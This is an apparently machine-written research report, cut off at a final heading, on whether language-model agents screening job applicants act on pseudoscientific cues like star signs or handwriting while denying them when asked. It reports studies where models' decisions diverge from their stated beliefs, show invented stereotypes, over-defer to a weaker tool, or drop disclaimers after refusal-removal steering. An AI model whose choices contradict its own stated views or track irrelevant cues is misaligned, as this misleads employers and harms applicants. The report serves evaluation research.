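# Do language models act on pseudoscientific beliefs when they make decisions as agents?

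## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train them on large amounts of text, then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. People now also use them for work that ends in a decision, such as sorting job applications.

Suppose a firm gives such a model its personnel database and asks for a shortlist of five accountants. The database lists each applicant's qualifications, years of experience, reference and star sign. The day before, somebody at the firm asked the same model whether astrology can tell good workers from bad ones, and it answered that astrology has no scientific basis. Two applicants for the fifth place have near-identical records, and one of them is a Taurus. Astrologers think well of Taurus for this kind of work. In hiring tips printed in *That next promotion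 might depend on whether you're a Leo* (Williams, 2023), the astrologer Susan Miller said that for checking every comma "you couldn't find a better sign". Does the model choose the Taurus more often than it would choose the same person with a different sign?

A *pseudoscientific cue*, such as a star sign or a handwriting report, is a piece of information that people claim has predictive power but that failed to predict when researchers tested it. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) uses the term "discriminant validity" for the requirement that irrelevant variables have no impact on hiring decisions. By that standard, an applicant's star sign should not affect the decision.

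A human reviewer may not catch the problem. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes a lab experiment in which people who chose between candidates without AI suggestions showed little bias, but those who saw severely biased suggestions followed them around 90% of the time.

### Agents and their decisions

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Li, Shirado and Das, 2025) describes an agent as a "goal-driven decision-maker that perceives and acts upon an environment". A language model becomes an agent when a program gives it a goal and some tools. The model writes a command, such as a database query, and the program runs it and returns the result as new text. This repeats until the model submits its answer, which here is five names. An *agentic task* is a task of this kind, in which the model's steps have consequences.

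When a model is asked directly about astrology, it can draw on the many discussions of that question in its training text, which contain a standard answer. When it makes a shortlist from the database, the star sign is one field among several, nobody asks about it, and the output is a list of names with no place for an opinion on astrology. So the model could have learned the right verdict on astrology without that verdict influencing the list. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) take seriously the possibility that, for probability judgments in general, a reported belief might be "simply an individual text output disconnected from any other output".

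Decisions are also less fine-grained than opinions. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of résumé screening, notes that a model may change a résumé's score without changing its shortlist recommendation. A star sign could therefore shift the model's assessment of every applicant but change its recommendation only for those near the cutoff.

### Stated and revealed belief

A model's *stated belief* about a cue is its answer to a direct question about whether the cue predicts anything. Its *revealed belief* is the belief that would explain its choices if it were choosing for the stated goal. Suppose the firm runs the same application 200 times, half with Taurus in the field and half with Gemini, and the model shortlists the Taurus version 61 times and the Gemini version 48 times. If the difference holds up in further runs, and the goal is to find good accountants, the model's revealed belief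 is that Tauruses make slightly better ones. The *stated-revealed gap* is the difference between the weight the cue gets in the model's answer (none) and the weight it gets in the model's choices.

The definition of revealed belief needs its "if" because a plain liking for Tauruses would produce the same shortlist. Yamin and colleagues address a general version of this problem by letting an agent's preferences depend on the action and the true state of the world, but not directly on the description of the case. Without that restriction, an observer could explain any pattern of choices by preferences alone. Holding the goal fixed and treating whatever it doesn't explain as belief is a similar convention. It makes the term usable, but it means we will sometimes call something else a "belief", so the reasons for a cue's influence are discussed separately below.

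Whether models have beliefs in any fuller sense is an open question, and nothing here depends on the answer. "Belief" is a summary of behaviour, and one can test whether it is a good summary. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did so in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases per domain they collected 16 outputs from a model, made up of one numerical probability, two ratings on a five-step scale and thirteen yes-or-no decisions. They then assumed that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all the outputs for a case. For a yes-or-no decision *j* the assumption reads

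logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ · logit(*z*)

where *a*ⱼ = 1 means "yes" and logit(*p*) is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The constant *α*ⱼ sets how readily the model says yes, and *β*ⱼ sets how sharply its choices respond to *z*. If a model's outputs had little to do with one another, no single *z* could predict them.

For highly capable models, a *z* inferred from some outputs predicted the held-out ones well, ranking them with a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the best models, the stated probability alone provided over 90% of that predictive performance. Both figures were much lower for weaker models. Yamin and colleagues found a compatible result on medical diagnosis tasks, where they elicited probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. The decisions contained some information that the stated probabilities left out, but not much in the strongest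 models.

These experiments don't show that the accountant problem is disappearing as models improve, because they test beliefs about a case (does this patient have kidney disease?), whereas the stated belief about astrology concerns a cue. A model could deny that star signs predict anything, yet give a Taurus applicant a 64% chance of doing well and an otherwise identical Gemini a 58% chance, and shortlist accordingly. Its choices would match its probabilities, but both would contradict its stated view of astrology. Smolin and Wilder also studied only single-shot decisions, without files to open or tools to call.

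Li and colleagues found a gap of the more familiar kind in older models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. The more advanced models showed little bias when asked directly, for instance, about the most likely gender of a person who had fled after a flood warning. The researchers then had the same models play characters of different genders, ethnicities and political views, and decide as those characters whether to flee. The decisions differed significantly between groups in nearly all the simulations, and more so in the more advanced models. This is weaker evidence for the accountant case than it seems, because a model playing a 42-year-old mother of two is portraying how such a person might act rather than picking the best option for an employer.

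### The same gap in people

Li and colleagues took their design from research on human employers. In an audit study they cite, hiring managers responded differently to résumés depending on the name and address, although the managers' survey answers showed no such bias.

A closer parallel to astrology comes from education. Many people believe that students learn better when teaching matches their "learning style" (visual, auditory or kinesthetic), but there is no good evidence for this. *The Effect of Correcting Neuromyths on Students’ and Teachers’ Later Reasoning* (Lithander, Geraci and colleagues, 2024) tested whether correcting this belief and 19 other myths about learning and the brain also corrects reasoning based on them. Between 79% and 94% of participants initially endorsed learning styles. Participants first judged a list of true and false statements. One group then reread the statements,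 another saw whether each was true or false, and the last also saw an explanation. A week or a month later, everyone judged the statements again and rated the reasoning in short scenarios that never stated the myth outright. In one, Juan has decided that he is a kinesthetic learner, so he moves around and chews gum while reading his textbook.

| Participants and delay | Feedback | Correct on myths | Correct on scenarios |
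|---|---|---|---|
| 110 students, one week | None | 35% | 43% |
| | True or false only | 73% | 66% |
| | With explanation | 74% | 68% |
| 122 students, one month | None | 42% | 30% |
| | True or false only | 54% | 36% |
| | With explanation | 63% | 41% |
| 104 teachers, one week | None | 33% | 35% |
| | True or false only | 35% | 35% |
| | With explanation | 41% | 41% |

Correcting the myths also improved students' answers on the scenarios, but less than on the myths themselves. After a week, the group that saw explanations did better than the group without feedback by 39 percentage points on the myths and 25 on the scenarios. After a month, the leads were 21 and 11 points. The response scales may explain part of the difference between myths and scenarios in the first experiment, because students judged the myths as true or false but rated the scenarios on a seven-point scale, where a neutral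 answer counted as wrong. The second experiment used five-point scales for both, and the estimated effect of a correction with explanation was still about twice as large on the myths (1.28 points) as on the scenarios (0.65).

Lithander and colleagues put more weight on the teachers, whose beliefs improved after feedback while their reasoning did not. The evidence for this is weaker than the student results. With an explanation, teachers gained 8 points on the myths and 6 on the scenarios. Only the first gain was statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size, and the simpler reading is that the teachers barely changed at all. The scenarios are also limited evidence for both groups, because participants rated Juan's reasoning instead of making their own decisions, and they might have approved of his moving around for reasons unrelated to learning styles.

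There is less evidence on what teachers do. Lithander and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Ferrero and colleagues, in which refutations temporarily changed teachers' beliefs but not their intention to use the myths in class. They also cite a Quebec survey in which 74% of respondents endorsed learning styles. Of those who did, about 65% regularly taught that way and only 2.4% reported not doing so. Most of these teachers were acting on what they said they believed, so bad practice alone doesn't demonstrate a gap between belief and action.

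Some people also use astrology in decisions about work. *Gen Z is looking to the stars for career guidance* (Burleigh, 2024) reports a survey by EduBirdie, a commercial writing platform, of 2,000 young Americans who already embraced astrology or related to it. In that group, 72% used astrology for important life decisions, 18% used it for career moves, and about 41% checked the star signs of prospective colleagues or bosses before considering a job offer. These figures can't be generalized to all young Americans, but some people do consult star signs when judging whom to work with. It is therefore plausible that an employer would record star signs or ask a model to take them into account.

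Williams describes workplaces where it is unclear whether talk about astrology affects decisions. Cat Lincoln runs a marketing company whose 22 employees know one another's signs, and "office astrology" is part of how she manages them. "We don't make business decisions based on astrology," Lincoln said. That may well be true, but an interview can't settle it. Williams also retells an anonymous Reddit post by a worker who gave colleagues a fake birthday that happened to fall under Leo, and then began receiving more challenging and promising projects from a boss who thought Leos suited to them. This is only an anecdote, but the same setup would work as a test, because when the sign is false, any change in the boss's behaviour must come from the label.

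### Why a model might use a cue it rejects

Leo's boss apparently thought that the sign predicted something. A model could make choices for the same reason, treating the cue as evidence about how the person will perform, whatever it says when asked directly. This report calls this *prediction*. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a hiring game that comes close to isolating it. Researchers from Princeton and the University of Chicago had models assign candidates from four invented ethnic groups to jobs and then told them whether each hire had succeeded. Candidates from all four groups were equally likely to succeed, but the models still formed stereotypes, and were more prone to this than people. There is no folklore about invented groups, and nobody in the game expressed a view that the models could have adopted, so the most likely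 explanation is that they saw a pattern in chance results.

A model might instead use the star sign out of *deference*. It doesn't believe the sign is informative, but the field's presence in the database suggests that someone wants it used. An experiment in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) shows how strongly supplied material can influence agents. Agents answering astronomy questions had access to AstroSage, a specialist model that scored 67.1% by itself, and a general model that scored 96.7% by itself. They would have done best to ignore AstroSage, but they used it in 99.8% of runs and averaged 68.5%. Detailed instructions for running AstroSage lowered accuracy from about 71% to 62%. The agents may have been deferring to whoever supplied the tool, or they may have wrongly expected a specialist to be better, and the results don't show which.

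The remaining possibility is *association*, which involves no judgment about evidence, either the model's own or anyone else's. In the text that models learn from, "Taurus" appears near words like "careful" and "detailed", which are also common in advertisements for accountants. That overlap alone might make the file look like a better match. Association can look like deference to an authority. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) compared how people and six models weigh a scientist's word against a spiritual leader's. On New-Age statements, people favoured the scientist and the models favoured the spiritual leader. The paper suggests a simpler mechanism than deference, in which a model learns which kind of source goes with which kind of talk and matches them.

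The three explanations imply different results for the accountants. If deference is responsible, the Taurus should lose the advantage once the employer says that astrology is nonsense. If prediction is responsible, that remark should matter less, and the advantage should remain when the database replaces the sign with a birth date from which the model can work it out. If association is responsible, replacing the word "Taurus" with a birth date should weaken the effect, and an equally irrelevant word with similar connotations should reproduce it. More than one explanation may apply at once.

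### What researchers have tested

No published experiment appears to have given a candidate-screening agent cues from astrology or graphology (the reading of character from handwriting) and then compared its choices with its own answers about those cues. Researchers have tested the parts separately. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), three small models rated whether astrology is real, averaging 1.1 on a scale from 0 ("definitely does not exist") to 3 ("definitely does exist"), but they made no decisions. Smolin and Wilder compared beliefs with decisions, but the information in their cases was mostly legitimate. The hiring game involved real choices and a worthless label, but the label had no traditional beliefs attached to it and no established verdict for a model to contradict. Other work covers requests that assume a myth about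 learning is true. All the evidence on star signs and handwriting in agentic screening is therefore indirect, and how far it applies depends on how closely each experiment resembles the accountant case.

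## Choosing the cues to test

To interpret a model's shortlist, researchers need a cue that is known to be useless for predicting the outcome. If Tauruses did make better accountants, a model that favoured them would be choosing well. A cue is suitable if people make a specific claim about what it predicts, that claim has failed a fair test, and the cue doesn't carry information about the outcome in some other way.

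Greenberg and Ferretti (2024), in *Can astrologers truly gain insights about people from entire astrological charts?*, use birth months to show what "specific" means. Anyone with a good empathy questionnaire can test the claim that people born in February are more empathic than others, but nobody can test the claim that you can tell a lot about people from their birth month, because no observation would contradict it.

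The experimenter also has to know what the belief predicts, and that can depend on the language of the test. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling Stereotypes From Social Reality*, studied Western star signs in China, where the usual name for Virgo means "virgin" and people think of Virgos as critical and fussy. Taurus is translated as "gold bull", and the Chinese stereotype of a Taurus is conscientious but also materialistic. Americans had no comparably strong stereotypes. A Virgo label might therefore affect how a model judges a résumé written in Chinese but not one written in English.

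### Astrology

Carlson's *Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (1983), which *Nature* published in 1985, is the best-known test of the claim that the positions of the sun, moon and planets at birth indicate a person's general personality traits. Astrologers helped to word the claim and design the test. Each participating astrologer received natal charts, which are maps of the sky at someone's birth. Each chart came with three sets of results from a standard personality questionnaire, one from the chart's owner and two from other people picked at random. Neither Carlson nor the astrologers knew which results were the owner's.

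Guessing would make the first choice correct a third of the time, and the advising astrologers predicted at least half. First choices were correct for 34% of 116 charts, 3.3 standard deviations below the prediction. First choices that the astrologers rated a close fit were no more likely to be correct than those they rated a poor fit.

In another part of the experiment, volunteers tried to pick out the astrologer's description of themselves from a set of three. They also scored 34%, but Carlson drew no conclusion from this, because the volunteers couldn't reliably recognise their own questionnaire results either. *Science versus the stars* (2008), however, provides evidence that people can recognise accurate descriptions of themselves. When its 52 students each chose between a true and a bogus summary, they identified their own personality-test profile more often than chance, but not their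 own astrological one.

Ertel (2009) disputes Carlson's verdict in *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests*. Ertel counted a chart as a success if the astrologer ranked the right profile first or second, which happened for 86 of the 116 charts, against 77.3 expected by chance (p = .054). The astrologers' ratings of fit also correlated weakly with the right answers (p = .04). Ertel considered this too little to establish astrology but enough to make Carlson's negative conclusion untenable. That seems too generous to astrology, because the astrologers fell far short of their own prediction, but Ertel's analysis is a fair reason not to reject astrology on the basis of 116 charts.

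Greenberg and Ferretti ran a larger test with the help of six astrologers. For each of 12 people, participants read 50 pieces of information about the person and chose that person's natal chart from five. The 152 astrologers in the main analysis had some experience and expected to beat chance. They averaged 2.49 correct answers (95% confidence interval 2.29 to 2.70), while guessing would average 2.4. Nobody got more than five right. The five people who called themselves world-class experts thought they had got about ten right but averaged 2.2.

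Tests of star signs alone are more relevant to the accountants than tests of natal charts, because the database field contains only the word "Taurus". Lu and colleagues found that sign did not predict personality among 173,709 Chinese participants, apart from a tiny difference in extraversion that season of birth explained. They then looked at 32,878 employees of a Chinese conglomerate whose application system didn't record star signs. Sign predicted neither the employees' latest performance score (p = .71) nor their average over five review periods (p = .95). This is the closest evidence to the accountant case, although it covers only people the company had already hired.

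Other large studies found similar results. Chopik (2025) reported that astrological sign explained less than 0.1% of the variation in personality among 324,929 people. Clearer Thinking's *We're launching a scientific test of astrology and anyone can participate* describes an earlier study in which signs predicted none of 37 life outcomes, including income and divorce. When Clearer Thinking repeated the analysis with randomly assigned signs, the results were almost the same, with one false positive among the 37 outcomes.

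Some older studies reported evidence for astrology. Edwards, March and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence and Individual Differences in Astrological Belief*, recount how the psychologist Hans Eysenck and two co-authors reported in 1978 that extraverts tended to be born under odd-numbered signs. Later researchers could reproduce this only with people who already knew some astrology and knew that the study was about it. Those participants had presumably described themselves to match their signs. Because a person's sign might really predict their answers on a questionnaire, an evaluation should define the outcome as something like a supervisor's score.

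### Handwriting

Graphologists claim that handwriting expresses personality and so can predict how well someone will do a job. Neter and Ben-Shakhar (1989), in *The predictive validity of graphological inferences*, combined 17 studies of this claim in personnel selection, covering 63 graphologists, 51 other judges and 1,223 handwriting samples. When the samples had meaningful content, the graphologists' judgments had modest correlations with the outcomes, from 0.15 to 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Psychologists with no training in graphology did better with the same samples. In the few studies that used neutral texts, the graphologists' correlations were close to zero.

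The judges were probably drawing on the text of the letters. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in a review of methods for selecting employees, point out that writers differ in verbal fluency, grammar and how they express emotion, all of which a reader can notice without knowing any graphology. When everyone copied the same passage from a book, there was no evidence that anyone could infer personality or job performance from the handwriting.

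Smaller studies have mostly found no evidence for graphology. The Center for Inquiry (1988) lists several, including one in which graphologists tried to match 40 successful people to one of eight professions and did not do significantly better than chance. Dazzi's *Graphology and Personality* compared, in two studies, graphologists' ratings of about 200 people with their scores on the Big Five, the traits that personality psychologists use most (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness). The ratings did not match the scores, and in the first study the graphologists hardly agreed with each other.

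An evaluation of graphology needs a cue that separates the handwriting from what the applicant wrote. A scanned cover letter is a poor choice because a model may prefer one letter to another for its grammar. A short report from a graphologist is better, provided the file states that the applicant copied a set passage. Otherwise, a model could reasonably suspect that the graphologist's judgment drew on the content of the writing.

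### Useless cues that carry useful information

Star signs have a similar problem, because they depend on dates of birth. The Chinese zodiac assigns one of twelve animals to each year, so anyone who knows an applicant's rough age can work out the exact birth year from the animal. Age is a clue to experience, although Schmidt and Hunter found that age itself has no validity for predicting performance in typical jobs. Among people with no more than five years in a job, they report a correlation of 0.33 between experience and supervisors' ratings. If the file doesn't list experience, a model that prefers a Rabbit to a Dragon might just be favoring the older applicant.

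For some zodiac animals, a belief that began with no basis could also create real differences between people. Lu and colleagues cite birth statistics that suggest Chinese parents avoid having children in Sheep years, which people consider unlucky. Parents who have children in those years anyway may differ from those who wait, and their children may grow up in smaller school cohorts.

A Western sign instead indicates the time of year someone was born, and so how old they were relative to their classmates. In England the school year starts on 1 September. Leos, born from late July to late August, are among the youngest in their class, and Libras, born from late September to late October, are among the oldest. Virgos fall on both sides of the cutoff. *The drivers of month-of-birth differences in children's cognitive and non-cognitive skills* reports that August-born children in England score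 over half a standard deviation below September-born children at age seven. At 16 the gap is just over a tenth of a standard deviation, but August-born children are still 5.8 percentage points less likely to reach the usual standard for staying in education.

It is less clear how much of this lasts into working life. According to the review *The Relative Age Effects in Educational Development*, some studies find that the gaps in school achievement disappear by age 14 or 15, while others find differences in education and earnings among adults. *Relative Age in School and Suicide among Young Individuals in Japan* found that people in Japan born just after the school cutoff were about two percentage points more likely to be attending or have finished college than those born just before. *How Much is that Player in the Window?* found the effect among the most valuable footballers but not among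 the richest businesspeople. In a commentary on that paper, Fumarco and Gibbs (2017) argue against expecting a general effect on careers, because school cutoffs vary.

Even a leak this small can justify a large cue effect when the options are otherwise tied, and a screening test creates such ties on purpose. In the data of Lu and colleagues, people born in summer were more extraverted than those born in winter by 0.03 standard deviations. In a random pair with one person from each group, the summer-born person would be more extraverted about 50.8% of the time. That difference is negligible for nearly every purpose. But if two applicants for a sales job have identical files, extraversion helps, and the firm can hire only one, the right policy is to pick the one with the summer birthday every time.

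It is better to remove this confound than to argue about its size, and Lu and colleagues did so by using birth dates a few days apart. They showed 351 Chinese human-resources professionals a résumé with the birth date "1995-08-20 (Leo)" or "1995-08-25 (Virgo)". The two dates are in the same season and on the same side of any September cutoff. On a six-point scale, willingness to hire averaged 4.55 for the Leo and 4.28 for the Virgo. An earlier experiment with 823 employed people found a similar penalty for a labelled Virgo compared with a Libra born five days later. When the résumé gave the same dates without naming the signs, over 90% of participants failed to identify the sign and the penalty disappeared, so the dates alone can't explain it.

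The same method works for the Chinese zodiac, because the animal changes at the lunar new year. Someone born on 1 February 2000 is a Rabbit and someone born a week later is a Dragon, even though the two are practically the same age.

Another option is to choose a pair of signs for which astrology and relative age favour different people. The boss in the Reddit story thought Leos were suited to challenging projects, but in England relative age slightly favours Libras over Leos. If a model gives the challenging project to the Leo, relative age cannot be the reason.

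### Personality types, learning styles and faces

Some popular candidates are harder to use. The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator is a questionnaire that sorts people into 16 types, each written as four letters such as INTJ. Critics object to the types because most people score near the middle of a scale, so a small change in their answers can move them to another type. But the underlying scores have some value. They overlap with the Big Five personality traits, and the scale for J ("judging", a preference for planning and order) overlaps with conscientiousness, which Schmidt and Hunter name among the traits that determine job performance.

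Suppose the Myers-Briggs J scale correlates at 0.5 with conscientiousness, which correlates at 0.3 with job performance, and there is no other connection. The J scale would then correlate with performance at 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the letter alone at a little less. Graphologists achieved about the same correlation when they read handwriting samples with meaningful content. An experimenter can remove the content from a handwriting sample, but the information in a Myers-Briggs type comes from the applicant's own answers and can't be removed without losing the cue. A model that prefers a J for an accounting job may be making a sensible inference from a crude measurement.

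The discredited claim about learning styles is that visual learners learn better from pictures and auditory learners from speech. To test it, researchers would teach some learners of each kind with pictures and others with speech, then give everyone the same exam. The claim doesn't imply that visual learners make better accountants, so learning style is of little use as a cue in a screening task. It fits an allocation task, such as deciding which of two training courses each employee should take.

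Even there, the instructions matter. If someone asks for diagrams, a model that provides them could just be respecting that person's preference. That explanation is less plausible if the stated goal is the highest possible exam score.

Physiognomy, the practice of judging character from faces, is the most complicated case. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, trace it from antiquity to Cesare Lombroso, whose nineteenth-century claim that criminals could be recognised by their physical features is thoroughly discredited. But more recent researchers have reported correlations between faces and political orientation, election results and sexual orientation. Critics reply that such results often reflect how people present themselves, for example through grooming, rather than anything biological. A photograph also shows approximate age and often suggests sex and ethnicity,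 and a model that responds to those raises a different and legally more serious problem than a belief in physiognomy.

Faces can also predict an outcome because other people act on them. If voters prefer a certain kind of face, it will predict election results even if it is unrelated to competence. The same might apply to a salesperson whose customers judge by appearance. This report later describes experiments in which models judge faces, and their results depend on which of these links between face and outcome the experimenters removed.

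### Sorting the cues

One might object that all this relies on the category of pseudoscience, which has no agreed boundary. Edwards and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether astrology belongs in it. Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, called astrology a pseudoscience because he thought it made no testable predictions. Eysenck replied that it did, and that it would be a pseudoscience only if those predictions failed.

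The evaluation requires only that a practice's predictions have failed. Its methods and its proponents' attitude to criticism don't affect whether an employer should use it. A cue's status can therefore change with the evidence. In 1982 Eysenck and a co-author thought that the "Mars effect", a reported link between athletic success and the position of Mars at birth, would probably replicate. It did not, and the original results seem to have come from adjusting the definition of an eminent athlete after the fact. An evaluation can treat the Mars effect as a failed claim now, but should have treated it as an open question in 1982.

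A list of myths is only a starting point for choosing cues. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, reproduce 50 statements from a well-known book debunking psychological myths. One of them, that handwriting reveals personality, is a usable cue. Many others aren't, because they don't describe how individuals differ (that we use only 10% of our brains, for instance). Others are false only as worded. The list includes the statement that the polygraph "accurately detects dishonesty", but a polygraph could fall well short of accuracy and still do better than chance.

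The candidate cues fall into three groups. A *clean* cue has failed its tests and has no known connection to the outcome. A *leaky* cue has also failed its tests, but it reveals something else that might be relevant to the outcome. For a *contested* cue, there is a reasonable case that the cue itself carries some information about the outcome.

| Cue | What else it might tell the model | Group |
|---|---|---|
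| Western star signs, birth dates a few days apart | Nothing known | Clean |
| Western star signs, birth dates months apart | Relative age at school, season of birth | Leaky |
| Chinese zodiac animals, different birth years | Age, and through it experience | Leaky |
| Graphologist's report on a copied passage | Nothing known | Clean |
| Handwritten letter | Grammar, fluency, what the applicant chose to say | Leaky |
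| Learning style, when the goal is an exam score | Little, if the goal is explicit | Clean |
| Learning style, when the goal is vague | What the person would enjoy | Leaky |
| Myers-Briggs type | Conscientiousness and other traits | Contested |
| Photograph of a face | Age, sex, ethnicity, grooming, how others will react | Contested |

If a model's choices follow a clean cue in the direction of the lore, no fact about the applicants justifies that pattern. The reason could still be prediction, deference or association. It is also possible that any extra detail would have shifted the decision, so the decision task needs a placebo cue. With a leaky cue, the same result is ambiguous unless the file already contains the leaked information or that information favors the opposite choice. For example, a model could use someone's Chinese zodiac animal to estimate their age without contradicting its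 claim that the zodiac predicts nothing.

Contested cues can show that a model's choice contradicts its stated view, even though they can't show that the choice was bad. If a model says that faces reveal nothing about competence and then picks the more competent-looking of two otherwise identical applicants, its choice contradicts its answer whether or not faces do reveal competence. To interpret such a result, the experimenter has to know exactly what the model denied. A model could deny that faces reveal character but still hold that they help to predict sales.

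## Asking the model what it believes

The firm with the accountants asked its model whether astrology can distinguish good workers from bad ones. The firm could have asked this in several formats. In a true-or-false question, the model accepts or rejects a statement. On a rating scale, it chooses how strongly it agrees. A probability question asks for a number, and an open question lets the model answer in its own words.

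Researchers disagree about how much the question format matters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reviews the conflicting results. In one study, models' multiple-choice answers looked almost random after the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. Another found stronger effects without fixed options, and a third found that multiple-choice and open answers mostly agreed. Using more than one format is safer than trying to pick the best one.

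### True-or-false items

Koopman and Zuccon asked four models to label each of their 50 psychological myths "True" or "False" and then explain the answer. Two models accepted 8% of the myths each, and the other two accepted 22% and 24%. In an earlier study, junior psychology students accepted 63% and senior ones 51%.

These are totals over the whole list, which includes the claims about handwriting and learning styles, so we can't tell from them what any model thinks of graphology. Some of the items are also debatable. A well-informed model might accept, for example, that psychiatric labels stigmatize and harm people, which the list counts as a myth. Because "False" is the right answer to every item, a model that tends to reject sweeping statements would score well without any knowledge of handwriting. An evaluation should mix in true statements of the same kind, such as "Conscientious people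 tend to do better at work".

Models generally accepted the most myths when the user's statement began with "I truly believe" and the fewest when it began with "I'm very sceptical of". Koopman and Zuccon also tried giving the models a text before they answered, either the top result of a web-text search or a passage that a model had written on request for or against the myth.

| Model | Myth alone | With search result | With passage attacking the myth | With passage defending the myth |
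|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8% | 10% | 0% | 51% |
| Llama 4 17B | 8% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 20% | 0% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 16% | 8% | 41% |

Koopman and Zuccon call the search results an effective remedy, which seems generous. The number of myths each model accepted changed by at most four out of 50, and Gemini's went up. The last column, which shows the results after the models read a short defence of each myth, is more relevant to hiring. GPT-4o accepted 1.7 times as many myths, Llama 3.3 three times as many and Gemini more than six times as many. The prompt asked the models to answer "given the following information", so they may have been reporting what the passage implied without accepting it themselves. But a graphologist's report in an applicant's file also assumes a myth is true, and an agent has to decide what to do with it.

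### How firmly the model holds the answer

The astrology rating of 1.1 out of 3 came from a rating-scale question, "Do you think astrology / star signs are real or not real?" A 1 on this scale means "probably does not exist", so the three small models were hedging more than denying. They gave vampires 0.8 and the Loch Ness monster 1.2. (A neutral option, where a scale has one, also affects how large a stated-revealed gap appears.)

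*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* tests how such answers change when researchers alter a model's internal representations. Each layer of a model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers are associated with particular tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. In one condition, the researchers removed the refusal pattern. In another, they computed the average difference between the representations of "yes" and "no" answers in about 2,500 example answers on whether a language model is conscious. They then added that difference to the model's numbers at one layer while it answered the survey, a technique called *steering*.

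Removing the refusal pattern raised the astrology rating from 1.11 to 1.64. Steering toward consciousness raised it to 2.15, slightly above "probably does exist". Ratings for all 13 supernatural items rose under both interventions, and steering raised the vampire rating to 2.12.

Neither intervention gave the models any information about astrology, so their disclaimer must have rested partly on something other than the evidence. The steered models probably weren't just saying yes to everything, because they were about as accurate as before on true-or-false questions about the facts of a short story. More plausibly, they had begun to answer more like an ordinary person, since their answers about religion and life satisfaction also moved toward those of human respondents. If so, the disclaimer was part of the character of a careful assistant, which an employer's instructions can also change.

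This is still limited evidence about the accountants, because the models are tiny by current standards and nobody steers a hiring agent this way. The experiment shows that a model can drop the disclaimer without being given any argument against it, but it doesn't show that a star sign in a database is enough to cause this.

A detailed explanation of why astrology fails is also weak evidence that a model firmly rejects astrology. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) steered a model along a pattern that tracked its agreement with statements, and its reasons changed along with its verdict. On a question about toads and frogs, the model stressed their differences when steered toward "no" and their shared classification when steered toward "yes". To defend the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it reasoned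 that *i* comes before *h*.

Researchers have better ways to test how firmly a model holds a belief. One is to challenge what it says. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses a fixed challenge, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and records whether the model stands by its claim. Another is to set a task that depends on the claim without asking about it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses code whose correct fix depends on the claim, and estimates that depend on it only through several steps of reasoning.

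A model can reject a claim when asked to evaluate it and still use it to solve problems, so the two kinds of test can disagree. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained a model to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but when asked to critique a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. The researchers had planted this belief, whereas any belief in astrology would come from ordinary training.

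Tests of how firmly a model holds a belief should take place in separate conversations from the main question, because they can change the answer. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), asking models to state their confidence made them easier to talk out of their answers in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset.

### Who makes the claim, and in what setting

Questions about a cue often mention who believes in it, as in "Astrologers say that Virgos are careful. Is that right?" *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* suggests that the speaker can affect the answer. Its experiment used New-Age statements that sound profound but mean nothing, attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader, and measured their credibility on a scale from 1 to 7. People had given the scientist 4.34 and the spiritual leader 3.69. Six models answered both as themselves and in the role of individual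 human participants, and they rated the spiritual leader higher in ten of the twelve combinations of model and role.

The researchers then wrote equally meaningless statements in the vocabulary of physics, with words like "entropy" and "decoherence". The spiritual leader's rating fell in all twelve combinations, by between 0.4 and 4.6 points, while the scientist's never rose by more than 0.9. Ten combinations now favoured the scientist. For these models, credibility depended on whether the speaker suited the content. There were only two statements of each kind, so the size of the effect could be specific to them, but questions about a cue should still leave out the speaker, since this is easy to do.

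The setting can matter even more. In another of the paper's experiments, the models read about an invented village and rated how likely various explanations of local events were to be true, from 0 to 100. When no villager endorsed them, spiritual explanations (for instance, that the spirits of a burial ground had sent a summer fever) averaged between 0 and 7. In one variant, a villager who was good at predicting the river's level said that a river spirit showed him what would happen. Although his remark had nothing to do with fevers, the average rating for spiritual explanations rose from 7 to 30 in DeepSeek-V3 and from near 0 to 21 in Llama 3.3. It stayed near 0 in Qwen3.5. Models instructed that they had lived all their lives in a village where everyone knows that spirits exist gave spiritual explanations average ratings between 26 and 63.

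A personnel database with a column for star signs suggests that someone takes them seriously. Researchers should therefore ask the model whether star signs matter twice, once without the database and once with it in view. Suppose the model gives star signs no weight in its first answer and some weight in its second, and then favours an employee listed as a Taurus. Its choice would contradict the first answer but match the second. The problem would then be that the setting changes the model's belief, and there would be little gap between its answer and its choice in that setting.

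### Why "Is astrology real?" is the wrong question

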